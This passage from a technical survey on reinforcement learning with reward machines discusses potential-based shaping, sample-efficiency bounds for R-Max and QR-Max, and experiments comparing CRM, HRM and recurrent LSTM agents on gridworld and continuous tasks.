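For tasks that never finish, the natural goal is to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting. If Φ depends only on the state, the shaping rewards over n steps sum to Φ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀). This sum divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so shaping doesn't change any policy's average reward.

In a patrol of four locations with a reward of 1 for each complete lap, potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the four automaton states produce a reward of 0.25 at each of the first three locations. At the fourth, the agent receives 1 for the lap and loses 0.75 as the potential returns to 0, which leaves 0.25, so shaping spreads the reward evenly over the lap.

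Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, extend average-reward shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Their shaping reward is

Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ for the original task. The agent doesn't know a*, so it uses its current estimate.

These rewards no longer shift all actions in a state equally. Suppose two actions are equally good, but Φ is higher by 1 for the first because the designer recommends it. The learned value of the first action is then lower by 1, so an agent that chose the action with the higher value would take the one the designer did not recommend. Jiang and colleagues therefore add Φ back to the learned values before choosing, which recovers the optimal policy. They state explicitly that the agent shouldn't aim for the optimal policy of the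 shaped task. The substitution used for Q-learning shows that this method also amounts to choosing starting values.

Their potential comes from advice written as a safety formula, such as "a human is always visible" for a cleaning robot that finds more rubbish near people. An algorithm finds the state-action pairs from which the robot can be sure never to violate the formula. These pairs get a high potential, and other pairs get a lower one, for example reduced in proportion to their distance from the nearest safe state. Finding the safe pairs requires knowing which movements the robot and the human can make, so the automaton alone is again not enough.

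The formula is only advice, and the best cleaning policy may violate it, since rubbish also collects in empty rooms. Shaping can still find such a policy, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it did so faster than learning without advice. Shielding, an alternative method, can't find it because it blocks every action that violates the formula.

### Potentials that reward unvisited automaton states

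*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses a different potential for tasks that repeat in rounds. Its automaton has several accepting sets, and the agent must visit each infinitely often. During each round, the agent keeps a list of the automaton states it hasn't yet visited. States on the list have a positive potential, and visited states have potential 0.

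Cai and colleagues' worked example suggests that this shaping can change the optimal policies, although they cite the 1999 theorem to show that it doesn't. In the example, the agent moves from q₀ to q₁ and then to q₂, and earns the same positive shaping reward for each move. The second reward can be that large only if q₁ has potential 0 when the agent leaves it, but q₁ had a positive potential when the agent arrived. The two terms for q₁ therefore don't cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus for every new automaton state in every round.

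With the algorithm's constants and the example's potential, each bonus is about 0.01, almost exactly the reward for reaching an accepting state. This is harmless in the example because the task is to visit three places in order, so the agent has to pass through all the automaton states anyway. In an automaton with branches, the agent could earn more by visiting states that the task doesn't require.

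We could keep both the bonuses and the theorem if the agent's state included the list and the potential were proportional to the number of automaton states visited so far in the round. Each new state would then earn a bonus, and the agent would give back the total when the round ended and the count returned to zero.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential can also improve as the agent learns. Value iteration on the automaton assumes that every subgoal takes one step, but after some training the agent may have found that getting the coffee takes about five steps and reaching the office another four. Updated potentials could reflect these step counts.

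Bahrpeyma calls shaping dynamic only if the rule itself changes during training. By this definition, ordinary reward-machine shaping is static. The shaping reward changes when the agent fetches coffee because the automaton state changes, but Φ(u₀) and Φ(u₁) stay fixed.

The guarantee can survive a changing potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this for shaping rewards of the form

γΦₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(xₜ),

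where Φₜ is the potential at time t. Here the number that the agent adds on arriving in a state is the same number that it subtracts on leaving, so the sum still telescopes. The guarantee fails if the agent changes the potential between the two. Suppose it picks up coffee while Φ(u₁) = 1, and an update then raises Φ(u₁) to 1.5 before the next step. The agent has received credit for 1 and now has to give back 1.5. Cai and colleagues' list causes the same kind of mismatch in the other direction.

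A changing potential is no longer equivalent to one fixed choice of starting values, even when the sum telescopes. If a replay buffer stores shaped rewards, old transitions carry old potentials, and the learner trains on a mix of several versions of the task. It is safer to store the original reward and compute both potential terms from the current Φ whenever the learner draws a transition. Each batch then comes from a single valid shaped task, although the learner has to adjust its values each time Φ changes. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of these changes relates to the learner's stability.

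Some recent methods revise the potential. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) derive it from the agent's own value estimates, and Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model to update it from preferences between trajectories. The 2012 result can apply to both if the terms match. Other systems use a language model to rewrite the reward program based on training results. Bahrpeyma classifies these as reward replacement, for which none of the shaping theorems hold without a separate proof of how the new reward relates to the original task.

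## How much do these methods save over an agent that only sees the automaton state?

Counterfactual copies, options and shaping rewards all use the automaton's transition and reward functions. The product baseline uses neither and sees only the current automaton state. That state already gives it the memory it needs for the task, so any samples these methods save over the baseline must come from something other than memory.

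### Counting what the agent has to learn

The saving is easiest to calculate for model-based learners, which estimate what each action does and then plan with those estimates. R-Max, a standard algorithm of this kind, treats an action in a given state as unknown until the agent has tried it there m times. The agent plans as if unknown actions lead to the highest possible reward, so it tries them.

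On the product MDP, R-Max learns |S||U||A| outcomes separately, where |S|, |U| and |A| are the numbers of environment states, automaton states and actions. QR-Max also sees the automaton state but learns movement once for all automaton states, so it has |S||A| movements and |S||U| automaton responses to learn. If the automaton is deterministic, one observation of each response is enough.

Trapasso and colleagues use a 15 by 15 grid with four actions and eight automaton states as their reference case. R-Max has to learn 7,200 outcomes, while QR-Max has to learn 900 movements and 1,800 automaton responses, each of which it needs to observe only once. With m = 39, the value in their experiments, R-Max needs up to 280,800 visits and QR-Max up to 36,900, which is 7.6 times fewer. Giving the agent the automaton in advance removes the 1,800 response observations and raises the factor to 8. On this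 count, nearly all of the saving comes from sharing the movements across automaton states, which an agent can do without knowing the automaton.

Trapasso and colleagues also prove a guarantee for QR-Max. Let N be its total number of required visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most of the order of

(HN/p) log(N/δ),

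where H is the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards negligible and p = ε(1 − γ)/(2R), with R the largest reward per step. The argument is that an optimistic policy can only be bad if its plan depends on something unknown. The agent then runs into something unknown within H steps with probability at least p, and it can do so at most N times before everything is known.

The theorem supports how the number of samples needed grows with |U|, but not the actual sample counts. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, H is 53 and p is 0.005, so the bound multiplies the number of required visits by more than 10,000. The proof also needs a far larger m than the 39 used in the experiments. On the reference grid, with δ = 0.05, its formula requires about 13 million tries of each action just to estimate the rewards.

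### What the regret bounds assume

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over T steps compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Two groups have bounded it for probabilistic reward machines, in which the same event can lead to different automaton states. For example, a warehouse robot may arrive at the pick-up point and find that the item isn't ready.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the agent knows the whole machine, including its probabilities. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, and it counts those tries per cell and action, whatever the automaton state was. For episodes of H steps, the main term of its regret grows as

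√(H|S||A|T),

up to logarithmic factors. A general-purpose learner on the product MDP can't guarantee better than √(H|S||U||A|T).

The difference is a factor of √|U|, or about 2.8 for eight automaton states. The difference in steps is a factor of |U|, as in the count of visits, because the average loss per step falls in proportion to 1/√T. With eight states, the product learner therefore needs eight times as many steps to reach the same average loss.

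However, the main term is guaranteed to dominate only once T reaches H³|S|³|A|². In the smallest of Lin and Zhang's test environments, a river with five positions, two actions and episodes of ten steps, that is 500,000 steps. On the 15 by 15 grid with episodes of 250 steps, it is nearly three quadrillion. Before that, another term that doesn't involve |U| can be larger, and then the bound doesn't show an advantage.

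The experiments suggest that the advantage appears much sooner. Lin and Zhang compared their algorithm with UCBVI, the product learner it is based on, in warehouses of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells. Over 16 runs at each size, their algorithm had lower regret, and the difference grew with warehouse size.

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, assume less. Their agent sees the environment state and the automaton state but has to learn how both change. The main analysis takes the reward distributions as known, though Bourel and colleagues say that learning them adds only slightly to the regret. Tasks never end, and the bound for one version of their algorithm grows as

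D√((|U|²E + |S|²|A|)T),

where E is the largest number of relevant events in any automaton state and D measures how long it can take to get from one state of the product MDP to another. The corresponding bound for a product learner is D|U||S|√(|A|T).

On the reference grid with E = 3, the factor in front of D√T is about 450 for the structured learner and 3,600 for the other learner. This again favours the structured learner by a factor of eight, this time in regret rather than steps, but both numbers are upper bounds and may not be tight. With a different type of confidence interval, the ratio is roughly √|U|.

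Of the two terms under the square root, the automaton contributes 192 and the movements contribute 202,500. Learning how the automaton behaves therefore takes very little experience compared with learning how the agent moves, provided the agent can see the automaton state.

### QR-Max on three gridworlds

Trapasso and colleagues tested these predictions with R-Max, QR-Max and QR-MaxRM, a version of QR-Max that is given the automaton and adds counterfactual updates. They also ran tabular QRM, which is the same algorithm as Q-learning with CRM. Any action could fail, usually by sending the agent sideways. Training stopped when the learned policy's return over 10,000 test episodes did not differ significantly from the optimal policy's.

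In the first task, the agent has to fetch a letter from the opposite corner of an empty 10 by 10 grid, return to the start for coffee, and take both to an office in a third corner. In the second, set in a 12 by 9 office with walls and decorations, it has to patrol four locations, collect mail and coffee in either order, and go to the office. The third is a 15 by 15 maze with two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the better machine gives a reward of 1,000, and delivering coffee from the other gives 1. The table gives the mean number of training steps over 10 random seeds.

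| | Letter and coffee | Patrol and deliveries | Two coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-MaxRM | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QRM | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
| R-Max ÷ QR-Max | 3.4 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| QR-Max ÷ QR-MaxRM | 3.5 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

Sharing the movements cuts the number of steps by a factor of 3 to 11, and the version that knows the automaton appears to cut it by a further factor of 4 to 8.

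QRM also knows the automaton, yet it needed more steps than plain R-Max on two of the three tasks. On the task with two coffee machines it needed 120 times as many, because the way the agent explored mattered far more there than whether it knew the automaton. QRM explored by choosing a random action one time in ten, so once it had learned to deliver coffee from the nearby machine, it rarely reached the better one farther away. In the version of the maze without slips, delivering the better coffee takes 57 steps, but even with γ = 0.9 it is worth 2.7 at the start, more than any delivery of ordinary coffee. Counterfactual copies can teach the agent what to do with the better coffee, but they don't make it explore as far as the machine. R-Max does go there, because it assumes that untried actions are valuable.

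UCBVI is a fairer comparison for QR-Max because it is also model-based and also seeks out what it hasn't tried. Its best variant needed between 4 and 14 times as many steps as QR-Max on the three tasks above and two harder ones, even though Trapasso and colleagues gave it a planning horizon based on the length of the optimal route. An appendix to their paper derives a far larger advantage from the theoretical bounds, with 2,700 samples for QR-Max and 3.5 trillion for UCBVI. However, the formula they give for UCBVI comes to 14 billion, and the figures for both algorithms leave out the dependence on accuracy, so they don't predict how long training will take.

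A version of QR-Max for continuous states groups similar states into cells. It reached near-optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a DQN that saw the same state and the automaton state needed more than 500. QR-Max shares what it learns about movement across automaton states, but it also uses a table instead of a neural network, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the sharing contributed.

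### Sharing movements or knowing the automaton?

Further experiments by Trapasso and colleagues let us separate the two. They ran five tasks on each of three office maps, with 30 random seeds, and added two algorithms. One is the product baseline, Q-learning on the product MDP. The other, R-MaxRM, is R-Max with counterfactual copies, so it knows the automaton but doesn't keep a shared model of movement.

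For each pair of algorithms, the table shows the steps the first needed divided by the steps the second needed. The ranges cover the three maps, and the automaton state counts include the final state.

| Task | Automaton states | Q-learning → QRM | R-Max → R-MaxRM | R-Max → QR-Max | QR-Max → QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 1.5–1.9 | 2.7–2.9 | 2.0–2.6 | 2.8–2.9 |
| Mail | 3 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.8–3.0 | 1.6–2.8 | 2.9–3.0 |
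| Coffee and mail | 5 | 2.6–2.9 | 3.5–5.4 | 3.5–5.1 | 5.0–5.1 |
| Patrol | 5 | 3.3–3.6 | 3.8–4.6 | 3.2–4.4 | 4.9–5.1 |
| Patrol, then coffee and mail | 9 | 5.5–6.1 | 9.5–12.3 | 7.5–9.9 | 9.3–10.8 |

For Q-learning, counterfactual copies saved between a third and five-sixths of the steps, a speedup of 1.5 to 6 times. The speedup grew with the size of the automaton but always stayed below the number of non-final states (2, 4 or 8), which is the number of useful updates QRM makes per step. This is the most direct measurement of what CRM adds to the product baseline in a gridworld.

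R-Max gained more from the copies, and on the longest task it gained more than one would expect from the number of automaton states. Without copies, it has to complete the early stages repeatedly to gather experience in the later ones. That is difficult on these maps because slipping onto a decoration ends the episode. On the largest map, even the optimal policy completes the longest task in 6.55 per cent of episodes.

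QR-Max achieved nearly the same saving without knowing the automaton. Across the 15 combinations of task and map, it needed between 0.99 and 1.49 times as many steps as R-MaxRM. Both algorithms use the fact that actions move the agent in the same way in every automaton state. R-MaxRM copies each step to all automaton states, while QR-Max stores each movement once. For this type of learner, knowing the automaton in advance reduced the number of steps by at most a factor of 1.5 compared with learning its behaviour along the way.

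In the last column, QR-MaxRM learned 3 to 11 times faster than QR-Max, which seems to contradict this. But QR-MaxRM has little left to gain from the automaton, because QR-Max only has to observe each automaton response once and the movements are the same for both algorithms. The savings are also suspiciously close to 3, 5 and 9, the numbers of automaton states. And QR-MaxRM got faster as the tasks got harder. On the smallest map, it needed 10,964 steps to learn to deliver coffee, but only 4,107 for the longest task.

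A likely explanation is that QR-MaxRM counts the same movement several times. Trapasso and colleagues write that it generates counterfactual experience and applies QR-Max's updates to that experience. If each copy adds one to the count for a movement, a single step with nine automaton states would count as nine tries. The agent would then treat the movement as known after about 4 real tries instead of 39. The step counts fit this explanation: the smallest map has 432 combinations of cell and action, so 4,107 steps allow fewer than ten tries of each on average.

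Copying a movement nine times gives no new information about how slippery the floor is. If this explanation is right, QR-Max could get most of the same saving by lowering m to 4, without knowing the automaton. Trapasso and colleagues report that training time grows roughly in proportion to m, but they don't compare the two algorithms at the same number of real tries, which would show whether the explanation is right.

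In the paper's written summary, knowing the automaton gives a 10- to 50-fold reduction, but these step counts give a 2- to 12-fold reduction. For the longest task on the two larger maps, another table in the paper lists fewer steps for QR-MaxRM (3,767 instead of 8,396, and 5,806 instead of 14,717), although the figures for the other algorithms are identical.

### The experiments that introduced CRM and HRM

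Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM and HRM with the product baseline in four domains and tested each method with and without shaping. They plotted average reward per step over training, so their results show which method was ahead at each point, but not how many steps each one saved.

| Domain | Underlying learner | Runs | CRM | HRM | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | Q-learning | 60 | Quickly optimal on all tasks | Faster at first, then worse than CRM | Helped CRM and baseline, hurt HRM |
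| Office, coffee and mail only | Q-learning | 60 | Ahead of baseline by a smaller margin | Faster at first, then worse than CRM | Helped CRM and baseline, not HRM |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks or one | Q-learning | 60 | Far ahead of baseline | Faster at first, then usually worse than CRM | Helped CRM and baseline, not HRM |
| Coloured balls, ten tasks | Double DQN | 20 | Best | Faster at first, then worse than CRM | Hurt all three |
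| Coloured balls, one task | Double DQN | 20 | Best final policy | Worse final policy than CRM | No benefit |
| Robot running back and forth | DDPG | 20 | 9 laps per episode | About 6 laps | No benefit |
| Robot passing a line of points | DDPG | 20 | 120 steps to finish in some runs, but unreliable | Under 90 steps | No benefit |

CRM and HRM beat the baseline in every experiment, by a margin that depended heavily on how hard it was for the baseline to find a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless in the Minecraft-like game, whose tasks take up to five stages. They also ran the product baseline on the back-and-forth robot task for 30 million steps, more than three days of computing, and its policy was still no better than random. We can't express the saving as a ratio when the baseline never reaches the level of performance being compared.

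The gap was also larger when the agent was learning several tasks. The agent switched tasks after every episode, so the baseline could learn about each of the four office tasks in only a quarter of its episodes, while CRM could learn about all four from every step. Experiments with several tasks therefore overstate how much CRM saves on a single task.

CRM found the best policy on every task except the line of points, where the copies bring no earlier reward. The copies still helped a little there. DDPG trains one network for all automaton states, so seeing the same movement in several states may help it learn to run, but the experiment doesn't test this.

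Shaping helped on the grids, where every value started at 2, but not with neural networks, and starting values may again be the reason. When a table starts at zero, the negated potential makes ending an episode early look attractive, and a network's initial outputs are usually close to zero. In two of the ten coloured-ball tasks, the agent can end an episode early by touching the wrong ball, which counts as failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test the positive potential there, so it is unclear whether shaping itself or the sign of the potential caused the problem.

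### More information or more training?

The experiments with neural networks have a further problem because CRM's batches were |U| times as large as the baseline's, for both the robot and the coloured balls. CRM therefore trained on more stored transitions for each new step in the environment (a higher replay ratio).

The ten coloured-ball tasks need at least 77 non-final automaton states in total. If |U| counts all of them, CRM trained on at least 2,464 transitions per step, while the baseline trained on 32. Both made the same number of network updates, but each CRM update averaged over many more transitions and so was probably less noisy. The baseline could also have used larger batches.

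With tabular learning, the extra work consists of more updates per step, and the small coffee task shows how much these can do on their own. Suppose the product baseline stores its transitions and, right after its first delivery, replays the other three moves of the route in reverse order. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the delivery move has a value of 0.5, and the three moves before it get values of 0.225, 0.101 and 0.046, ending with the first move towards the coffee. CRM without replay needed two deliveries before that first move had any value.

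Extra replay can't fully replace CRM's copies, though, because it can only spread a reward that the agent has already found. After the two walks to the office without coffee, every transition the baseline has stored has a reward of zero, so replaying them changes nothing. CRM gets a reward from the same walks because its copies include what would have happened if the agent had been carrying coffee.

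On the back-and-forth robot task, the baseline never learned to complete laps, even with 30 million steps of data. Larger batches alone would hardly have fixed that, so the information in the copies must have mattered. On the coloured-balls task we can't tell whether it did, because the baseline did learn and part of CRM's lead may come from its larger batches.

The model-based results largely avoid this problem. R-Max and R-MaxRM both replan over their whole model whenever they learn something new, so neither is held back by too little computation. R-MaxRM still needed 2 to 12 times fewer steps than R-Max, which means the copies were valuable as data.

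A fair test with neural networks would include a baseline that trains on 32 × |U| of its own transitions per step, and a version of CRM that draws only 32 from its larger buffer. If the baseline with larger batches closed most of the gap, the saving would come mainly from extra training. If CRM kept its lead with the smaller batches, that lead would come from the information in the copies. Toro Icarte and colleagues' published comparisons include neither version.

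### The cost in computing time

Toro Icarte and colleagues also report average running times, given here for the methods without shaping.

| | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
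| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Robot running back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Robot passing a line of points | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

On a grid, each environment step takes almost no time to simulate, so the additional updates account for most of the running time. With neural networks, a graphics processor handles the larger batches in parallel, so a single task takes almost no extra time. With ten tasks, there are too many copies for parallel processing to help as much, and CRM takes more than seven times as long as the baseline.

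Shaping adds much less computation. It added under a second to the baseline's running time in the office environment, because the agent computes the potentials once and then does only a small sum after each step.

Whether CRM is worth using depends on how long each environment step takes. On the coffee-and-mail task in the office, a CRM run took nearly five times as long as a baseline run. In Trapasso and colleagues' tests of a similar task, counterfactual copies reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. If both figures applied to the same simulator, the baseline would finish first. But if a physical robot took one second per step, the 355,070 steps that Q-learning needed on Trapasso and colleagues' smallest map would take about four days, and QRM's 122,827 steps would take less than a day and a half.

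## How do automaton-based agents compare with recurrent ones?

An experiment has to include a recurrent agent to measure how much of an automaton agent's advantage comes from memory. A comparison with the product baseline can't measure this because that baseline already has the right memory.

### Four agents on one task

An experimenter could separate the effects of event labels, memory and the three methods by running four agents on the same task. In the table, each agent adds one thing to the agent in the row above.

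| Agent | What the agent sees | What the row adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, raw observations | Position or camera image | |
| Recurrent, with labels | The same, plus events such as "at the coffee machine" | Event detectors |
| Product baseline | The same, plus the automaton state | A correct memory |
| Product baseline with shaping, CRM or options | The same | More learning from each step |

Labels matter little on the small coffee grid, where the coffee machine is always at (3,6) and the agent knows its position. If the agent sees camera images instead, a network without labels has to learn what a coffee machine looks like, and its only feedback comes from the rare episodes in which it delivers coffee.

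The product baseline usually differs from the recurrent agent with labels in two ways. It receives the automaton state, and it uses an ordinary network, which is easier to train than a recurrent one. Testing a recurrent agent that also receives the automaton state would separate these effects. If that agent learned as fast as the product baseline, the automaton state would explain the whole gap, but if it learned more slowly, part of the gap would come from the difficulty of training a recurrent network.

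All the agents should also use the same learner and explore in the same way. This is awkward because CRM needs an off-policy learner, while experimenters often train LSTM agents with on-policy methods such as PPO. The recurrent agents could instead use a DQN with an LSTM inside it (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), which would leave the rest of the learner unchanged. If the experiment tests only shaping, PPO works for all four agents.

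### Splitting the gap by ratios

Suppose the recurrent agent with labels needs 1,000,000 steps to reach a given level of performance, the product baseline needs 100,000 and the CRM agent needs 10,000. The recurrent agent then needs 100 times as many steps as the CRM agent, with the memory accounting for a factor of 10 and the counterfactual copies for another factor of 10.

Subtracting the step counts instead would credit the memory with 900,000 of the 990,000 steps saved, or 91 per cent, only because it came first, when there were more steps to save. With ratios, a tenfold speedup counts the same wherever it occurs. When the speedups are unequal, their shares can be calculated from their logarithms. For example, a factor of 20 followed by a factor of 5 also gives a total of 100, with shares of 65 and 35 per cent.

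The split can still depend on the order in which the experimenter adds things. Shaping is a good example because a recurrent agent can use it too. The automaton runs in the background and computes the extra reward, and the agent never sees the automaton state. Suppose the four step counts are these:

| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with labels | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
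| Product baseline | 100,000 | 50,000 |

If the automaton state is added first, it contributes a factor of 10 and shaping a factor of 2. If shaping is added first, it contributes a factor of 5 and the automaton state a factor of 4. The total is a factor of 20 in either order, but the automaton state's share on a log scale is 77 per cent in the first case and 46 per cent in the second.

The two overlap because a reward for fetching coffee also helps a recurrent network learn that fetching coffee is worth remembering. Averaging over the orders gives factors of about 6.3 and 3.2, but reporting all four numbers is more informative.

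Adding CRM makes sense only after the agent has been given the automaton state. Each counterfactual copy of an experience needs the value of being in a different automaton state, and CRM can't get this from an LSTM because its hidden state describes only the history the agent actually went through.

Sometimes the ratio is undefined because the recurrent agent never reaches the target success rate. In the cue task from earlier, an LSTM without an exploration bonus still succeeded only half the time after 20 million steps. Suppose a product baseline with an automaton that stores the cue reached 90 per cent after 1 million. The experiment would show only that the ratio is more than 20. Training the LSTM for another 20 million steps without progress would raise this bound to 40, although neither agent had changed. If the LSTM never reached 90 per cent, the bound would keep rising for as long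 as training continued.

Lowering the target doesn't help here, because an agent can succeed half the time by guessing. The experimenter can instead report how many runs succeed within a fixed number of steps. The experimenter can also still report the ratio between the product baseline and the CRM agent, since both solve the task.

### What the published comparisons ran

Four published comparisons used different environments. Toro Icarte and colleagues used partially observable rooms, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* used moving balls, Krug and Neider used an office and a mountain car, and Dewidar and Umili (2025) used a grid with items in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. None of these comparisons included all four agents.

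| Environment | Memory of the agents without an automaton | Did they get the labels? | Same learner? | Methods added to the automaton agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observable rooms | LSTM, or the last 10 observations | Yes | Only with the last 10 observations | None in one version, QRM updates in another |
| Moving balls | LSTM | Not stated | Yes, PPO | None |
| Office and mountain car | Last 100 states | No | Both based on DQN | QRM-style updates |
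| Grid with items | Recurrent network | No, and neither did the automaton agent | Yes, A2C | None |

A2C, in the last row, is an on-policy actor-critic algorithm similar to PPO, but it does not limit how far each update can change the policy.

### Rooms joined by a hallway

Toro Icarte and colleagues use three environments, one of which is the cookie domain. Each has three rooms joined by a hallway, the agent sees only the room it is in, and its moves fail 5 per cent of the time. In the symbol domain, a sign in one room shows which symbol to touch elsewhere, sometimes with an arrow indicating the room. In the third domain, the agent must open two doors to reach some coffee, can carry only one key at a time, and must keep track of where the keys are.

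These tasks are hard because the agent sees the same few observations in the hallway on every trip, but the right direction depends on what it saw in the last room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained LSTM versions of A3C, ACER and PPO, policy-gradient algorithms from 2016 and 2017. These agents received the output of the event detectors, the colour of the current room and whether they were carrying a key. All did better than random behaviour, but none made much progress in any domain. The agents with a reward machine reached the best possible policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain.

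This result gives no sample-efficiency ratio because the LSTM agents never solved the tasks. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the automaton, because the automaton agents used double DQN, which learns and explores differently from the policy-gradient algorithms used by the LSTM agents.

A fourth, more informative baseline used double DQN with the same hyperparameters, network architecture and labels as the simpler automaton agent, but received its last 10 observations instead of an automaton state. It also made little progress, while the automaton agent did very well without any QRM updates. In this comparison, the automaton agent therefore had a large advantage even without a method that reuses experience. The gains from QRM updates described earlier were additional.

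Ten observations should be enough for an agent that walks straight from one room to the next, because the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than 10 steps. Early in training, however, the agent wanders, and by the time it reaches another room, its last 10 observations may show only hallway. An LSTM has no such fixed limit, so the gap to this baseline may overstate what a correct memory adds to a well-trained recurrent agent.

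The automaton agents also acquired their memory differently. They had to find the reward machine themselves, starting from 200,000 steps of random behaviour, and chose the one that best predicted which events could follow which. That objective gives useful feedback even if the agent never earns a reward, whereas an LSTM trained only to earn reward gets no such feedback. A closer comparison would use an LSTM that also learns to predict the next events from the same random steps.

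Toro Icarte and colleagues tuned the LSTM baselines a fair amount, running each algorithm at least 30 times per domain with randomly chosen network sizes and learning rates. At each point in training, they plotted the best result from any LSTM run but the median for their own agents, so the plots would have shown if even one LSTM run had solved a task. However, the search covered only settings such as network size and learning rate, not exploration bonuses or other ways of training the memory.

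*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first version of the study, used tabu search to find reward machines. The later version used a better search and got considerably better results, but its recurrent baselines were still A3C, ACER and PPO.

### A stack against an LSTM

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* compares the most closely matched learners. All three agents use PPO, but one has a pushdown reward machine, one has an LSTM and one has no memory.

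The agent moves among balls in a continuous space. It first has to touch eight balls numbered 2 to 9, each of which disappears when touched. The machine records on its stack whether each number was even or odd. The agent then has to work back through this record from the most recent entry, touching ball 0 for "even" and ball 1 for "odd". If the last three balls it touched were 4, 7 and 2, in that order, it has to begin with 0, 1, 0.

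Four of the eight numbers are even and four are odd, so there are 70 possible records. The LSTM has to store the whole record and retrieve it in reverse. With the machine, the stack stores the record, and the policy receives only the stack's top entry and the machine's current state. At any moment in the second phase, the policy only has to choose whether to touch ball 0 or ball 1.

On a 17 by 17 map, the agent with the machine completed the task almost from the start of training. The LSTM agent improved a lot but remained erratic and never caught up. On a 20 by 20 map, the agent with the machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while the LSTM agent didn't improve.

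None of the agents in this experiment used counterfactual copies, options or shaping, so those methods can't explain the gap. It must come from the memory or from the event labels, and it is unclear from the paper's description of the experiment whether the LSTM agent received labels. A modest change in map size also turned a slow learner into one that learned nothing, so it is risky to generalise from a single gap.

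An LSTM can store a sequence like this one. In one environment that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, the agent receives ten symbols on a fixed schedule and must then repeat them in reverse. An LSTM trained with PPO succeeded in 91 per cent of episodes after 10 million steps. But that agent receives the whole sequence whatever it does. In the task with moving balls, the agent must learn to steer towards eight balls before it has a complete record to remember, and it must remember that record before steering to the last two is reliably rewarded. The LSTM's failure on the larger map therefore seems more likely to come from this circular dependency than from a lack of capacity.

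### A hundred past states

Krug and Neider gave their DQN the last 100 states but no labels, while both of their automaton methods made the extra updates for every automaton state. Their comparison therefore covers only the first and last rows of the table of four agents, and it can't show where between them the gap arises.

It also has no recurrent network. In the office building, a state is a pair of coordinates, so 100 states make 200 inputs. A visit to the left office 30 steps ago appears in one pair of inputs and moves to the next pair a step later. The network has to learn separately for each pair of inputs that the visit matters. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so it can learn once to store a bit when the agent enters the office and keep it.

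Krug and Neider point out other problems with a fixed window: nobody knows in advance how long it should be, and longer windows make the network harder to train. Their test episodes lasted up to 500 steps, so an agent that took a long time over the second office could lose all record of the first. They also tested a car that has to climb the hill on its right, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the hill on its left. The automaton methods again did better than the DQN, though their policies were also less than optimal in the continuous environments.

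### Neural reward machines

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, change what the automaton agent knows. They give it the automaton but no event detectors. A neural network looks at the raw observation, which can be an image, and outputs a probability for each event. The agent then keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates these with

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · qₜ₋₁Mᵢ,

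where pₜ[i] is the probability of event i at time t, qₜ is the row of automaton-state probabilities, and Mᵢ is a matrix that shows where event i moves the automaton from each state.

In the coffee task, suppose the agent steps onto the coffee machine and the detector gives "coffee" a probability of 0.8. The probabilities for "no coffee yet" and "has coffee" change from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8). If the detector then gives "coffee" a probability of 0.1 in an empty corridor, they become (0.18, 0.82). The detector learns from the difference between the rewards predicted by this calculation and the rewards the agent received.

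The calculation is a recurrent network with hidden state qₜ, and the known automaton fixes how that state changes. Umili and colleagues report better results than deep reinforcement-learning methods that can't use such prior knowledge. Since the agent starts without labels, a correct automaton can evidently help even when the agent has to learn to recognise the events. But it learns this from rewards, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* describes sparse rewards as a known problem for these machines.

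Dewidar and Umili also make the matrices Mᵢ learnable. Their agent has neither the automaton nor the labels, only the correct number of event types, five. They compared it with recurrent agents on tasks such as visiting several items in a set order. Some tasks also included items to avoid throughout. The agents saw either their coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image. All used A2C with the same hyperparameters and five random seeds per task.

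The agent with the learned automaton generally earned more reward, especially in tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili think this is because breaking an avoidance rule brings an immediate penalty, which makes the meaning of the event easier to learn. Allowing the automaton 30 states instead of 5 made little difference.

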